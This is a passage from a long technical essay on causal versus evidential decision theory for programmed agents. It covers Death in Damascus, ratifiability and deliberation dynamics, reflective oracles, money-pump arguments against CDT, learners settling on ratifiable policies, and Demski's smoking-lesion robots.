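| Step | q | CDT value of Aleppo | CDT value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 8.0 | 82.0 |
| 1 | 0.468 | 42.6 | 47.4 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 44.7 | 45.3 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

Close to the resting point, each step reduces the remaining error by a factor of about eight. If q starts low, it rises towards 0.4375 in the same way. But an act with a credence of 0 can never gain any, so an agent that begins certain of Damascus stays certain of it, even though it values Aleppo at 80. The program should therefore start with some credence in every act.

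In the game with two ratifiable acts, the result depends on the starting point. An agent that begins 40% sure of choosing a becomes certain of a, while one that begins 30% sure of a becomes certain of b and gets half the payoff. A probability of exactly one third is also a resting point, but any small deviation from it grows. This kind of deliberation settles at a resting point near where it starts, whether or not another has a higher payoff.

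The programmer must also decide how a change in the act credences affects the agent's other beliefs. In the murder case, both acts are worth 0 when the agent thinks it is 50% likely to have the lesion. Joyce describes two ways of updating that lead to this credence. With "free" updating, the agent keeps its credence in the lesion given each act fixed, and it settles at a 60% credence in shooting. With "constrained" updating, it keeps the probability of each act given the lesion or its absence fixed, and it settles at 40%. Joyce leans towards the constrained method but has no decisive argument for it. The choice matters to his reply to Egan because he says that CDT leads the agent to lean towards refraining, which is true at 40% but not at 60%. If the agent's causal graph contains a fixed rule for how the lesion affects shooting, the constrained method fits the graph better. The formulas for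 Death in Damascus use the free method, because they keep the accuracy of the forecast fixed while q changes.

### What the agent does at the resting point

At q = 0.4375, the program has a pair of credences but must still select an act. Joyce holds that the agent may rationally pick any act with positive credence there, because all such acts have the same value. The agent will regret its pick, but he sees nothing wrong with that when no act is ratifiable. Frank Arntzenius agrees that deliberation can end in a distribution over acts, but he counts the regret against the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should end with an option.

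Joyce also changes what the act credences mean. They are forecasts during deliberation, but at the resting point they measure the strength of the agent's motives. The agent then believes that people with its motives go to Aleppo 43.75% of the time, but not necessarily that it has a 43.75% chance of going there itself. A program still has to break the tie, and if it does so alphabetically, it will always choose Aleppo. If the agent's world model includes this rule, q has to be 1, and the agent is no longer at a resting point. The agent can therefore stay at the resting point only if its model omits the tie-breaking rule or the program breaks ties at random.

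Numerical tolerance can unintentionally break the tie. In the table above, q falls toward 0.4375 without reaching it, so Damascus is always slightly better. If q starts below 0.4375, Aleppo is always slightly better. A program that stops when the changes in q are small and then takes the act with the higher value will therefore make the same choice as a program that evaluated the acts once, without deliberating.

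### Randomised acts

Harper's solution lets the agent choose a lottery over acts. Suppose a random device sends it to Aleppo with probability q, and Death can foresee the lottery but not its result. Death is then in Aleppo with probability 0.1 + 0.8q whatever the device selects. With q = 0.4375, both cities are worth 45 and so is the lottery. No alternative is better, so the lottery is ratifiable. The agent's actual average is also 45, since it survives 49.4% of the time and makes the journey, which lowers its payoff, 43.75% of the time.

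In *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, Halpern (2018) proves that, for finite sets of acts and states, some lottery over the acts is always ratifiable under two conditions. The first is that randomising carries no penalty. The second is that randomising provides no evidence of its own, meaning that the agent's credences given a lottery are the weighted average of its credences given the acts in it. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which can also be used to prove John Nash's result that games have equilibria. According to Halpern, Skyrms's deliberation process converges under the same conditions.

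An agent that can randomise may still have no ratifiable choice. If using the random device reduces the payoff by 1, the lottery in Death in Damascus is worth 44, while going straight to either city is worth 45, so nothing is ratifiable. Halpern thinks such a reduction is quite ordinary, because randomising takes mental effort, and so he doesn't share Harper's view that these cases are pathological. The problem can also come from how the predictor responds to randomising. In Halpern's example, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, it expects the agent not to choose, but in the red box if it expects the agent to randomise. An agent that plans to randomise or take the blue box would rather take the red, and one that plans to take the red would rather take the blue.

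For a similar reason, Joyce calls randomised acts "no panacea" in the murder case. If using the device gives the agent no evidence about its brain, the lesion keeps its original probability of 30% and shooting outright is worth 4. A lottery with probability p of shooting is worth only 4p, so it isn't ratifiable. Under Halpern's condition, choosing a lottery with p = 0.6 would raise the probability of the lesion to 50%, and the lottery would be ratifiable. A programmer who adds a random device therefore also has to specify what the agent should infer from using it.

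### Reflective oracles

All these calculations assume that Death's forecast has a fixed accuracy. If Death is instead a program that reads the agent's code, the agent has to reason about a program that is reasoning about the agent. If each tries to run the other, neither finishes. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any ordinary program will ever stop, doesn't solve the problem, because it can't in general predict programs that consult the oracle.

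Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an imaginary device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. Each question names a program M, which always returns 0 or 1, and a probability p. The oracle follows three rules:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
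- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, and may randomise.

Separate calls are independent, even when they ask the same question.

The third rule prevents paradoxes. Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M returns 1 with probability above 0.5, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer 1 and M would always return 0, which is a contradiction. A probability below 0.5 leads to a similar contradiction. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, which the third rule permits, M returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5 and there is no contradiction.

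A simple argument shows that suitable answers exist for a single question about a program that makes a limited number of calls. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, and let m(x) be the resulting probability that M returns 1. If m(0) is at most p, the oracle can always answer 0. If m(1) is at least p, it can always answer 1. Otherwise, m(0) is above p and m(1) is below it. Since m is continuous, m(x) equals p for some x between 0 and 1, and the oracle can answer 1 with that probability. To handle all questions at once, Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

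A CDT agent with two acts, 0 and 1, then needs only one call to the oracle. The construction assumes that the agent already has a model of what each act would cause, which is the input that Pearl's method also requires. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let E be a program that runs this model for both acts and then returns 1 with probability

[U(act 1) − U(act 0) + 1] / 2

E returns 1 with probability above one half exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and performs the act whose number is the oracle's answer.

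Suppose act 1 is going to Aleppo, and Death runs the agent's code and, 90% of the time, goes where the simulated agent goes. If the agent's probability of going to Aleppo were below 0.4375, Aleppo would be better, so the oracle would always answer 1 and the probability would be 1. If it were above 0.4375, the oracle would always answer 0 and the probability would be 0. The only consistent probability is therefore 0.4375. Death's simulation makes an independent call to the oracle, so Death can't learn from it which answer the agent will get, and the agent averages 45.

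The same construction works for several agents, each of which treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' acts form a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies of the others. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each plays heads half the time. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. When a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle, not the agents' own reasoning, determines which one they play.

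No ordinary program can serve as a reflective oracle for every question. Take any program X that outputs 0 or 1 if it stops. Let M pick a random number of steps, with every number possible, and run X for that long. If X has stopped by then, M returns X's output, and otherwise M tosses a fair coin. M therefore returns 1 with probability above one half if X eventually outputs 1, and below one half if X eventually outputs 0. If the oracle were an ordinary program, X could run a copy of it on M and output the opposite of its answer, which would make that answer wrong.

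A limited version of the oracle is computable. A programmer can convert a finite set of questions into a game if the programs they concern call the oracle only on questions from that set, and each program makes a limited number of calls. Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria then gives the oracle's probabilities. With n questions and at most B calls per program, the game has n × (2B + 1) players. Death in Damascus has one question, and E makes two calls because it runs Death once for each act, so the game has five players. The limited version is enough for an agent facing a known predictor, but not for one that considers every possible program as a hypothesis about its environment.

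### The cost of acting at the resting point

The agent averages 45 only if Death can't foresee how the agent breaks the tie. If Death predicts the final act with 90% accuracy, an agent that goes to Aleppo has a 10% chance of surviving and loses 10 by travelling, so its expected value is 0. An agent that stays has an expected value of 10. Weighted by the resting credences, the average is 0.4375 × 0 + 0.5625 × 10 ≈ 5.6. An observer who knew Death's record would therefore expect the agent to get about 5.6, even though the agent values whichever act it picks at 45.

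This gap matters more when there is a safe alternative. If someone offered the agent 40 for certain, it would refuse, because it values each city at 45.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes how a seller can profit from a CDT agent. The seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer knows all this. Whatever she predicted, at least one box contains $3, so the buyer's credences that the boxes are full add up to at least 1. At least one of these credences is therefore 0.5 or more, which gives that box a causal value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so a CDT agent buys a box. But the box it buys contains money only 25% of the time, so it loses an average of $0.25.

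In an extended version, the agent is certain to lose money. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The agent treats its own act on Tuesday like any other event, and it expects to lose $0.25 if the sale goes ahead. It pays the $0.20, although it could have kept its money by refusing both offers.

The seller can profit even if her predictions are right only slightly more than half the time. If she is right 51% of the time and puts $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3, the buyer values a box at one cent more than its price, and she makes about a cent per sale. Causal decision theorists can reply that nobody could predict them well enough. This reply is much weaker for a program than for a person because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, the seller can predict a deterministic program perfectly if she has its source code.

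In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that the argument depends on the agent evaluating the boxes with the credences it had before deliberating. On the version of CDT he prefers, an option must be best at the time of choice. Buying either box fails this test, and so does buying nothing, because an agent sure it will buy nothing thinks both boxes are probably full. So the agent should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the agent will resolve its indecision, the agent makes an average profit of $0.50 and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can, no state is stable, and Schwarz suggests that buying nothing may be better or that rationality may give no guidance.

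A program can use this reply only if it has a random source that the seller can't predict. Even then, CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking a box outright, so the programmer has to add a rule that makes the agent randomise. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a variant in which the seller watches for randomisation and empties the boxes if she sees it. Randomising then causes a loss, so the agent buys a box without randomising and loses money as before.

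Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated* defends CDT in a closely related case by appealing to risk aversion, but concedes that this can't explain all of CDT's problems. A buyer with a credence of 0.5 in each box faces an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1, and might reasonably decline. But a seller who is 99% accurate could put $90 in the boxes and still make $0.10 per sale on average. Few buyers are risk-averse enough to refuse an even chance of gaining $89 or losing $1.

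A more promising change gives the agent a set of credences instead of a single one, and judges each option by its lowest expected value across the set. For each box, the set includes a credence on which that box is probably empty. Buying either box then has a worst-case value of −$0.25, so the agent keeps its money. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 on every credence in the set. In Death in Damascus, if q can be anything from 0 to 1, Aleppo's worst value is 0 and Damascus's is 10. The agent therefore stays in Damascus and values this at 10, which is also what it should expect. Unlike ordinary expected utility, however, this rule violates the principle that an agent should always accept at least one of two bets when exactly one of them will win.

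Oesterheld and Conitzer call the sale a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. That description fits a program that evaluates its options once and whose code the seller can read. A program with a private random source and a rule for using it avoids being exploited by the basic offer. In a related argument, Abram Demski finds that less money can be extracted from the gap between causal and evidential expectations as the act becomes less probable. He is unsure how much weight such arguments deserve.

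Insisting on ratifiable acts doesn't prevent every loss of this kind. Schwarz discusses a case, also from Gallow, in which an agent holds one of three boxes and can pay $60 to swap it for the next. A predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the box after that, and −$100 in the remaining one. If the agent expects to swap, it thinks its current box contains −$100 and the next contains nothing. If it expects to keep its box, it thinks that box contains nothing and the next contains $100. Either way, it expects to be $40 better off by swapping, so swapping is ratifiable. Yet agents that swap pay $60 for an empty box, while agents that don't swap lose nothing. Schwarz replies, as two-boxers do, that the predictor gave the swappers worse boxes.

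### Agents that learn the values of their acts

A reinforcement learner can reach similar resting points without deliberating. Bell and colleagues study learners that keep a running estimate of the reward from each act and favour the act with the highest estimate. The learners' environments respond to their policies as well as to their acts. In one example, a self-driving car tries careful and aggressive driving on random days and finds that careful driving works better. Once many such cars are on the road and other drivers know they are careful, those drivers start cutting them off.

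Aryal and colleagues cite a theorem by Bell and colleagues that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy. The theorem requires that the learner keep trying every act, take the act with the highest estimate more and more reliably, and have estimates that become accurate if the policy settles. If a policy included an act that was worse than another under that policy, the estimates would eventually reflect the difference and the learner would move away. Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists when transitions and rewards change continuously with the policy.

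However, the learner may never settle. A learner that uses epsilon-exploration heavily favours one act at any given time, so it can't hold its probability of going to Aleppo at 0.4375. Bell and colleagues prove that if the long-run share of each act settles, every act with a positive share must give the same reward when the agent always takes it. In this version of Death in Damascus, always going to Aleppo gives 0 and always staying gives 10, so the two cities can't both have a positive share. Another of their results rules out Aleppo as the only city with a positive share, provided exploration is spread out in a natural way. So if the shares settle, the learner stays in Damascus almost all the time and gets an average reward of about 10, though it occasionally switches to Aleppo for a while.

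A softmax learner does better because it can mix acts, giving those with higher estimates higher probabilities and gradually becoming more decisive. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of the problem in which the only ratifiable policy goes to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In tens of thousands of runs of 5,000 rounds each, it reliably found that policy if it became decisive slowly enough. But they also construct a three-act problem in which the learner moves away from the only ratifiable policy, an equal mix of the acts, whenever it gets close. They suspect that neither kind of learner settles in a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies its policy, if the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning.

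The ratifiable policy need not be the best one. If Death responds only to the policy, an agent that goes to Aleppo with probability q averages 10 + 150q − 160q². This average peaks at 45.2 when q = 0.469, slightly above the 45 at the ratifiable policy, q = 0.4375. But at q = 0.469 Damascus yields 47.5 on average and Aleppo 42.5, so a learner would drift back towards 0.4375. The loss is tiny here but large in Newcomb's problem, where the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring can avoid this loss, because the theorem then requires only that the acts it still takes have equal average rewards. It can settle on one-boxing, as long as it never collects enough evidence that the second box would have added to its reward.

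## What the agent may learn about itself from its own choice

In the murder case, an agent that finds itself leaning towards shooting learns that it probably has the lesion. A choice can be evidence of this kind only if some cause of the choice is hidden from the agent. If the agent has observed every cause, it learns nothing new about them from its choice, and CDT and EDT give the same values.

### When the act carries no news

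To derive this from the causal graph, divide whatever lies upstream of the act into what the agent has observed, o, and what it hasn't, s. If o includes every direct cause of the act, the rule for the act is P(a given o), which doesn't mention s. The product of the rules is then:

P(s and a given o) = P(s given o) × P(a given o)

Dividing both sides by P(a given o) gives:

P(s given o and a) = P(s given o)

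The left side is the weight EDT gives to the hidden state, and the right side is the weight CDT gives it. Statisticians say that o "screens off" the act from s.

Suppose half the people in a population have a lesion that always causes cancer. Of those with the lesion, 90% crave cigarettes, compared with 10% of the others. The lesion affects smoking only through the craving. Of the people with the craving, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. As before, smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10.

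| What the agent has observed | P(lesion given smoking) | P(lesion given abstaining) | EDT values: smoke, abstain | CDT values: smoke, abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | 0.26 | −6.4, −2.6 | −4, −5 |
| A craving | 0.9 | 0.9 | −8, −9 | −8, −9 |
| No craving | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |

An evidential agent abstains when it doesn't know whether it has the craving, but smokes once it knows. A causal agent smokes in every row.

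The division requires P(a given o) to be above zero. Once a deterministic program has worked out its own output, EDT has a value for only one act. The derivation therefore shows that the two theories agree about acts that still have a probability above zero, but it does not cover other acts.

### The tickle defence

Philosophers used this point to defend EDT long before anyone applied it to programs. Ellery Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality* argues that EDT gives the same prescriptions as CDT, even in Newcomb's problem. This is called the tickle defence, after an imagined tickle that the agent feels in its little finger whenever the million is in the box. An agent that has felt the tickle learns nothing more about the box from its own choice.

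Real agents don't have such convenient tickles, so Eells relied on a "metatickle", a proposition describing the agent's own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause of the act and the state can influence a rational agent's act only through those beliefs and desires. If the agent knows them, they screen off its act from the common cause. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes his claim that EDT gives correct prescriptions to an agent that appropriately monitors its own deliberation.

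*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) says that Eells also assumed that the common cause doesn't work by changing the agent's decision rule. He thought an agent would attribute its rationality to its training and genes, and would consider any effect of the common cause on its rationality negligible. This assumption is doubtful for a program, because a predictor that reads source code is reading the decision rule. But the program may also be able to read its own code, in which case the rule is among the causes it has observed.

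A second gap appears when an agent can fail to do what it chooses. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* notes that the agent's choices can screen off the hidden state even when its acts don't. Suppose a robot sometimes moves after choosing to stay still, and a damaged robot does so more often. Even though the robot knows what it chose, a movement would still be evidence of damage. The gap closes if damage doesn't affect how often each choice goes wrong.

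Brian Skyrms's objection concerns how an agent would acquire the metatickle. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) sets it out using a model of gradual deliberation, in which the agent shifts its credence towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. As the agent becomes certain of either act, it also learns its own motives, so the correlation between its act and the box's contents shrinks continuously to zero.

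Let q be the agent's credence that it will one-box, and suppose the gap between P(full given one box) and P(full given two boxes) is 0.98 × 4q(1 − q). EDT favours one box whenever the gap exceeds 0.001, because the added chance of the million is then worth more than the extra $1,000. At q = 0.5 the gap is 0.98, so q rises. At about q = 0.9997 the gap has fallen to 0.001 and the two acts have equal value. Any further rise would make two boxes better and push q back down. The agent therefore ends up almost certain of one-boxing, unless it began with q below about 0.0003, in which case it becomes certain of two-boxing. CDT forbids one-boxing, so the two theories still disagree.

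Eells replied that an agent under pressure to act avoids indecision late in its deliberation. Huttegger objects that this attitude to urgency isn't one of the agent's preferences, and that Eells has therefore built a new decision theory instead of reconciling evidential and causal decision theory.

Huttegger's own repair lets the correlation decay even when the acts have equal value, because an agent that hasn't finished learning about its motives has no reason to stop thinking. The agent may lean towards taking one box at first, but as the correlation weakens, the extra $1,000 makes two boxes the better choice, and it ends up certain that it will take both. He says conflicts with CDT remain only when an agent expects not to be fully effective, as the robot that moves by accident does.

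Khan finds that the repair doesn't carry over to Death in Damascus. In her version, survival is worth 10 and the journey costs 1. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo after the correlation disappears. Staying in Damascus is then worth 10x and fleeing to Aleppo is worth 9 − 10x, so the agent should flee if x is below 0.45 and stay if it is above. The choice therefore depends on how the correlation disappears, because that determines x. This doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, where taking two boxes is better whatever the probability of a full box. A programmer who relied on Huttegger's method would have to specify how the correlation disappears, and the agent might settle firmly on one city where Joyce's causal agent would mix the two.

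Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* mentions a more drastic view, that deliberating agents should always treat their acts as evidentially independent of the past. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes without any metatickle. A program that adopted this view would ignore its own track record, as with Joyce's evidential autonomy.

### Robots that don't know what they want

If self-knowledge makes causal and evidential decision theory agree, a test case needs an agent that lacks self-knowledge. The usual smoking lesion problem is a poor test because an evidential agent told about the lesion would abstain whether or not it had the lesion, so its smoking would not correlate with its lesion. Abram Demski's 2017 essay *Smoking Lesion Steelman* constructs a case without this flaw.

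Demski's robots have two modules. One holds the world model, and the other uses that model and the robot's utility function to evaluate acts. The world model has no access to the utility function or the calculation. Half the robots love smoking and the other half don't, and a hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this but can't see the list.

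| | Smokes, killed | Smokes, spared | Abstains, killed | Abstains, spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover's utility | −90 | 10 | −100 | 0 |
| Other robots' utility | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

A causal smoke-lover assigns a probability of 0.5 to being destroyed whether or not it smokes. Smoking has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 and abstaining has −50, so it smokes. The other robots assign smoking an expected utility of −51, so they abstain.

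For the evidential robots, Demski adds epsilon-exploration, so that every robot smokes at random with a small probability ε. The robots that don't love smoking have no other reason to smoke. If the smoke-lovers also smoked only at random, smoking would be no evidence that a robot loved smoking. The smoke-lovers would then calculate −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, and start smoking deliberately. But if all the smoke-lovers smoked deliberately, nearly every smoker would be a smoke-lover. Smoking would then be worth about −90 and abstaining about 0, so they would stop.

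The smoke-lovers settle between these extremes, at a rate of kε. The probability of being killed given smoking is then k/(k + 1), and given abstaining it is about 0.5. The two acts have equal value when

10 − 100 × k/(k + 1) = −50

which gives k = 1.5. If the other robots smoke 1% of the time, evidential smoke-lovers smoke 1.5% of the time. The hunter kills them all the same, so they nearly always end up with −100, while causal smoke-lovers end up with −90.

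A commenter derived the general result and checked it with a simulation. Evidential smoke-lovers smoke at a rate close to ε as long as they make up less than 90% of the robots. Above 90%, a robot already expects to be killed, so it has less to lose by learning that it is a smoke-lover. If 95% of the robots are smoke-lovers, they smoke about 53% of the time.

Demski concedes that this is a bad way to build an agent, but doesn't think it is an unrealistic extrapolation of the AI systems of the time. The agent's ignorance has to be genuine, however. Another commenter described an agent that can attempt a mission immediately or first compute whether it will succeed. Success is worth 100, failure is worth −1,000, and the agent starts with even odds. The computation lowers utility by 10 and will move the probability of success to 1% or 99%. Computing first is worth 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000)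 − 10 = 34.5, while an immediate attempt is worth −450. The commenter argued that an evidential agent would treat attempting the mission as a sign that it had computed a 99% chance, and so value an immediate attempt at 89. Demski correctly replied that the agent knows it hasn't run the computation, so the attempt isn't evidence of a good result, and the commenter largely accepted this.

### Treutlein's reversed payoffs

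Johannes Treutlein answered Demski with different payoffs for the same robots. A smoke-lover gets 10 if it smokes and is killed, −90 if it smokes and survives, and 0 if it abstains. The other robots get −100 from smoking and 0 from abstaining. Smoking might, for example, be pleasant at first but make the smoker terribly ill later, so that only a robot about to die should do it.

A causal smoke-lover still assigns a probability of 0.5 to being killed. It values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that no other robot would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover and about to be killed. It therefore values smoking at about 10 and smokes, and it gets 10 because the hunter kills it.

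EDT's success here depends on what the robots already do. If smoke-lovers currently smoke only by random exploration, smoking is not evidence that a robot is a smoke-lover, and a smoke-lover using EDT also calculates −40 for smoking and abstains. So Treutlein's answer is one of two stable outcomes.

A commenter defended CDT's answer with a story about a magic sword. Good people who take the sword gain 10, while evil people who take it suffer lifelong itching, which a good person values at −90. Nobody knows for certain which type they are, so in a society where half the people are evil, even a good person seems right to leave the sword alone. She might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it and conclude that she is good, but the problem excludes this kind of information.

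The defence works if the agent's only evidence is what its world model contains. But the evaluation module has to use the smoke-lover's utilities to get −40, so the robot already contains the information that it is a smoke-lover. Treutlein traces the problem to the robot multiplying the probability that it isn't a smoke-lover by a smoke-lover's utility. If it used the other robots' utilities for that possibility, both types would calculate the same values, and their choices would reveal nothing about their type. Every robot would then smoke in Demski's case, where smoking would be worth −45.5 and abstaining −50, and none would smoke in Treutlein's. This approach is consistent, but it discards information that the evaluation module already uses.

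| Smoke-lover's design | Demski's payoffs | Treutlein's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, utility function hidden from the model | Smokes | Abstains, losing 10 |
| EDT, utility function hidden from the model | Mostly abstains, losing 10 | Smokes, or abstains if smoke-lovers already do |
| CDT or EDT, utility function visible to the model | Smokes | Smokes |

The easiest solution for a programmer is to let the model read the utility function. The choice of decision theory then makes no difference in either case.

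Some hidden causes are harder to expose. Demski describes an absent-minded football fan who forgets which team is his favourite but nearly always buys that team's merchandise on impulse. Suppose there are four teams, his own team's mug is worth 10 to him, any other team's mug is worth −10, and his impulse purchases are right 90% of the time. EDT values whichever mug he buys at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. CDT holds his favourite team fixed as an unobserved cause, so each mug has a 25% chance of being right and a value of −5, and a fan who follows CDT buys nothing.

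Demski explains such impulses in an agent that follows CDT or EDT as a tiny bonus that its evaluation adds to the favourite team's products. The bonus breaks the tie between four mugs that an evidential fan values equally, so he buys the right one, but it is too small to raise a mug's value from −5 to above 0. Demski thinks EDT mistakenly confuses evidence with influence, while CDT mistakenly discards the evidence along with the influence.

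### Combining the two rules

Demski looked for a rule that would keep the evidence without treating it as influence. An agent using his rule first updates on having chosen an act, as EDT does, and then compares all the acts by intervention, as CDT does:

Act a is acceptable if, given that the agent chose a, no act b has a higher value under do(b)

Demski later recognised this as a version of Jeffrey's ratifiability.

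In Demski's robot case, the rule allows each type of robot only one action. Smoking raises a smoke-lover's utility by 10 whether or not the hunter is coming, so only smoking is acceptable. It lowers the other robots' utility by 1, so only abstaining is acceptable for them.

Under Treutlein's payoffs, smoking and abstaining are both acceptable for a smoke-lover. If p is the agent's credence that it is a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 100p − 90 and abstaining is worth 0. If the agent has chosen to smoke, p is close to 1, so smoking is better by about 10. If it has chosen to abstain, p is at most 0.5, so smoking is worth −40 or less and abstaining is better.

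The football fan has five acceptable acts. If he has chosen a mug, he is 90% sure that it is the right one, and swapping it for another would be worth about −9.3. If he has chosen to buy nothing, he has learned nothing about his team, and buying any mug would be worth −5. The rule therefore permits him to buy the right mug, a wrong mug or no mug. Demski has to assume that something else, such as the fan's impulse, selects the right solution.

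Choosing the solution with the highest expected utility, given that the agent chose it, can lead the agent to avoid an action only because it would be bad news about itself. This is the mistake the rule was meant to prevent. The method selects smoking under Treutlein's payoffs and a mug for the fan. But suppose the smoke-lovers also hate being smoke-lovers, which lowers their utility by 1,000. Choosing to smoke then has a value of about −990, because it reveals that the agent is a smoke-lover. Choosing to abstain leaves p at 0.5 and has a value of −500, so the agent abstains.

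Demski had earlier suggested ranking acts by "gain", which is how much better an act is than its alternative once the agent has updated on choosing it. Under Treutlein's payoffs, smoking has a gain of 10. Treutlein pointed out that abstaining has a gain of 90 − 100p, which is 40 when p is 0.5, so ranking by gain picks abstaining. Using CDT to choose among the solutions doesn't help either, because CDT needs credences, and each solution comes with its own. Demski concluded that apparently no good general way to choose exists. A program can identify the stable choices, but it still needs a starting point or a tie-breaking rule to select one.

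### An agent that knows its own odds

When no single act is acceptable, an agent can turn to lotteries over acts, as Harper proposed. Demski used such lotteries to argue that CDT and EDT agree for any agent with enough self-knowledge. The lottery that the agent settles on can be represented by a node L in the causal graph, with an arrow from L to the act. If L is the act's only direct cause, an agent that knows L has observed every direct cause. By the derivation above, the act then gives the agent no further evidence about anything upstream, so CDT and EDT assign the same values and permit the same lotteries.

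The argument depends on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Both theories use the same graph, and give more than the minimum probability only to acts with the highest value | The theories may differ because they have different descriptions of the problem, or because the agents don't follow them |
| Every act has at least a small probability ε | EDT has to divide by zero, though CDT doesn't |
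| The agent knows L while it compares its acts | The act is evidence about L, and so about any forecast based on L |
| Nothing except L directly influences the act | The result of the lottery may be evidence about something upstream, such as the forecast of a predictor that can foresee it |

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent chooses by a lottery, and the predictor knows the odds but can't foresee the result. The predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of one-boxing. An agent that knows it one-boxes 1% of the time then assigns a 1% chance to the box being full, whichever act the lottery selects. Under both EDT and CDT, one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. A lottery that favoured one-boxing wouldn't be stable, because two-boxing would still be worth $1,000 more under either theory. EDT and CDT agents therefore both take two boxes except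 when they explore. They also defect against a copy of themselves if the copy has its own source of randomness.

If the predictor can foresee the result of the lottery, the fourth assumption fails and the theories disagree again. EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both. Similarly, if Death can foresee the result, an evidential agent stays in Damascus to save the cost of the journey, while a causal agent still randomises.

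An evidential decision theorist can object to the third assumption. Demski's agent treats its lottery as known and compares acts, but it could compare lotteries instead. A lottery that one-boxes 99% of the time yields $990,010 on average, and one that one-boxes 1% of the time yields $10,990, so an evidential agent that compared lotteries would choose the first. A commenter made the related point that choosing an act is excellent evidence about the lottery behind it, and that Demski's rule sets the act without letting the agent use this evidence.

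Demski acknowledged that letting EDT choose among lotteries would invalidate his conclusion. He replied that an agent can't be certain of its lottery and also condition on having chosen a different one, though he later called this reasoning too fast. The two requirements do conflict, but this doesn't show that the agent should give up comparing lotteries. A designer who wants an evidential agent to take one box can reject the assumption that it already knows L.

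The argument doesn't require perfect self-knowledge. If the agent knows its lottery to within a small margin, it can learn only a little from its act about the causes of the lottery, so the causal and evidential values differ only a little. Demski also gives a version without dice, in which the agent's own act credences replace the lottery. In rock-paper-scissors against someone who predicts her well, a player who becomes sure she will play rock will start to prefer scissors. So her credences stay uncertain, and her knowledge of them largely screens off her act from their causes.

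Demski used this to derive a constraint on causal graphs. If an event still changes the probability of an act after the agent knows its own odds of choosing that act, the graph should show the event as an effect of the act. A perfect predictor's forecast would then count as an effect, and a CDT agent would take one box. Most causal decision theorists would reject this graph, because the predictor filled the box before the agent acted. Demski became less optimistic after considering the blackmail letter, where an agent that learns only from its own experiments wrongly concludes that paying prevents the disaster.

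### Betting against the difference

Demski also argued that CDT agents can lose money whenever an act has a positive probability and its causal and evidential values differ. This argument is more general than Oesterheld and Conitzer's, which relied on particular sales designed to cause such losses.

Take the causal agent that gives one-boxing a credence of 0.01 and faces a 99% accurate predictor. Its CDT value for one-boxing is $19,800, and its EDT value is $990,000. Before it decides, a bookmaker offers it a bet that takes effect only if it one-boxes. The bookmaker will then pay it whatever it gets from the boxes minus $19,800, and if the result is negative, the agent pays the difference. An agent betting on its ordinary credences values this at

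0.01 × ($990,000 − $19,800) = $9,702

so it gladly buys the bet for $200. When it chooses between the boxes, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for $100. The agent now evaluates its acts causally. Under do(one box), it expects $19,800 from the boxes, so the bet is worth nothing. Under do(two boxes), the bet is void. The agent therefore sells, and has lost $100 whichever act it performs. If the EDT value had been the lower one, the bookmaker would have reversed the bet.

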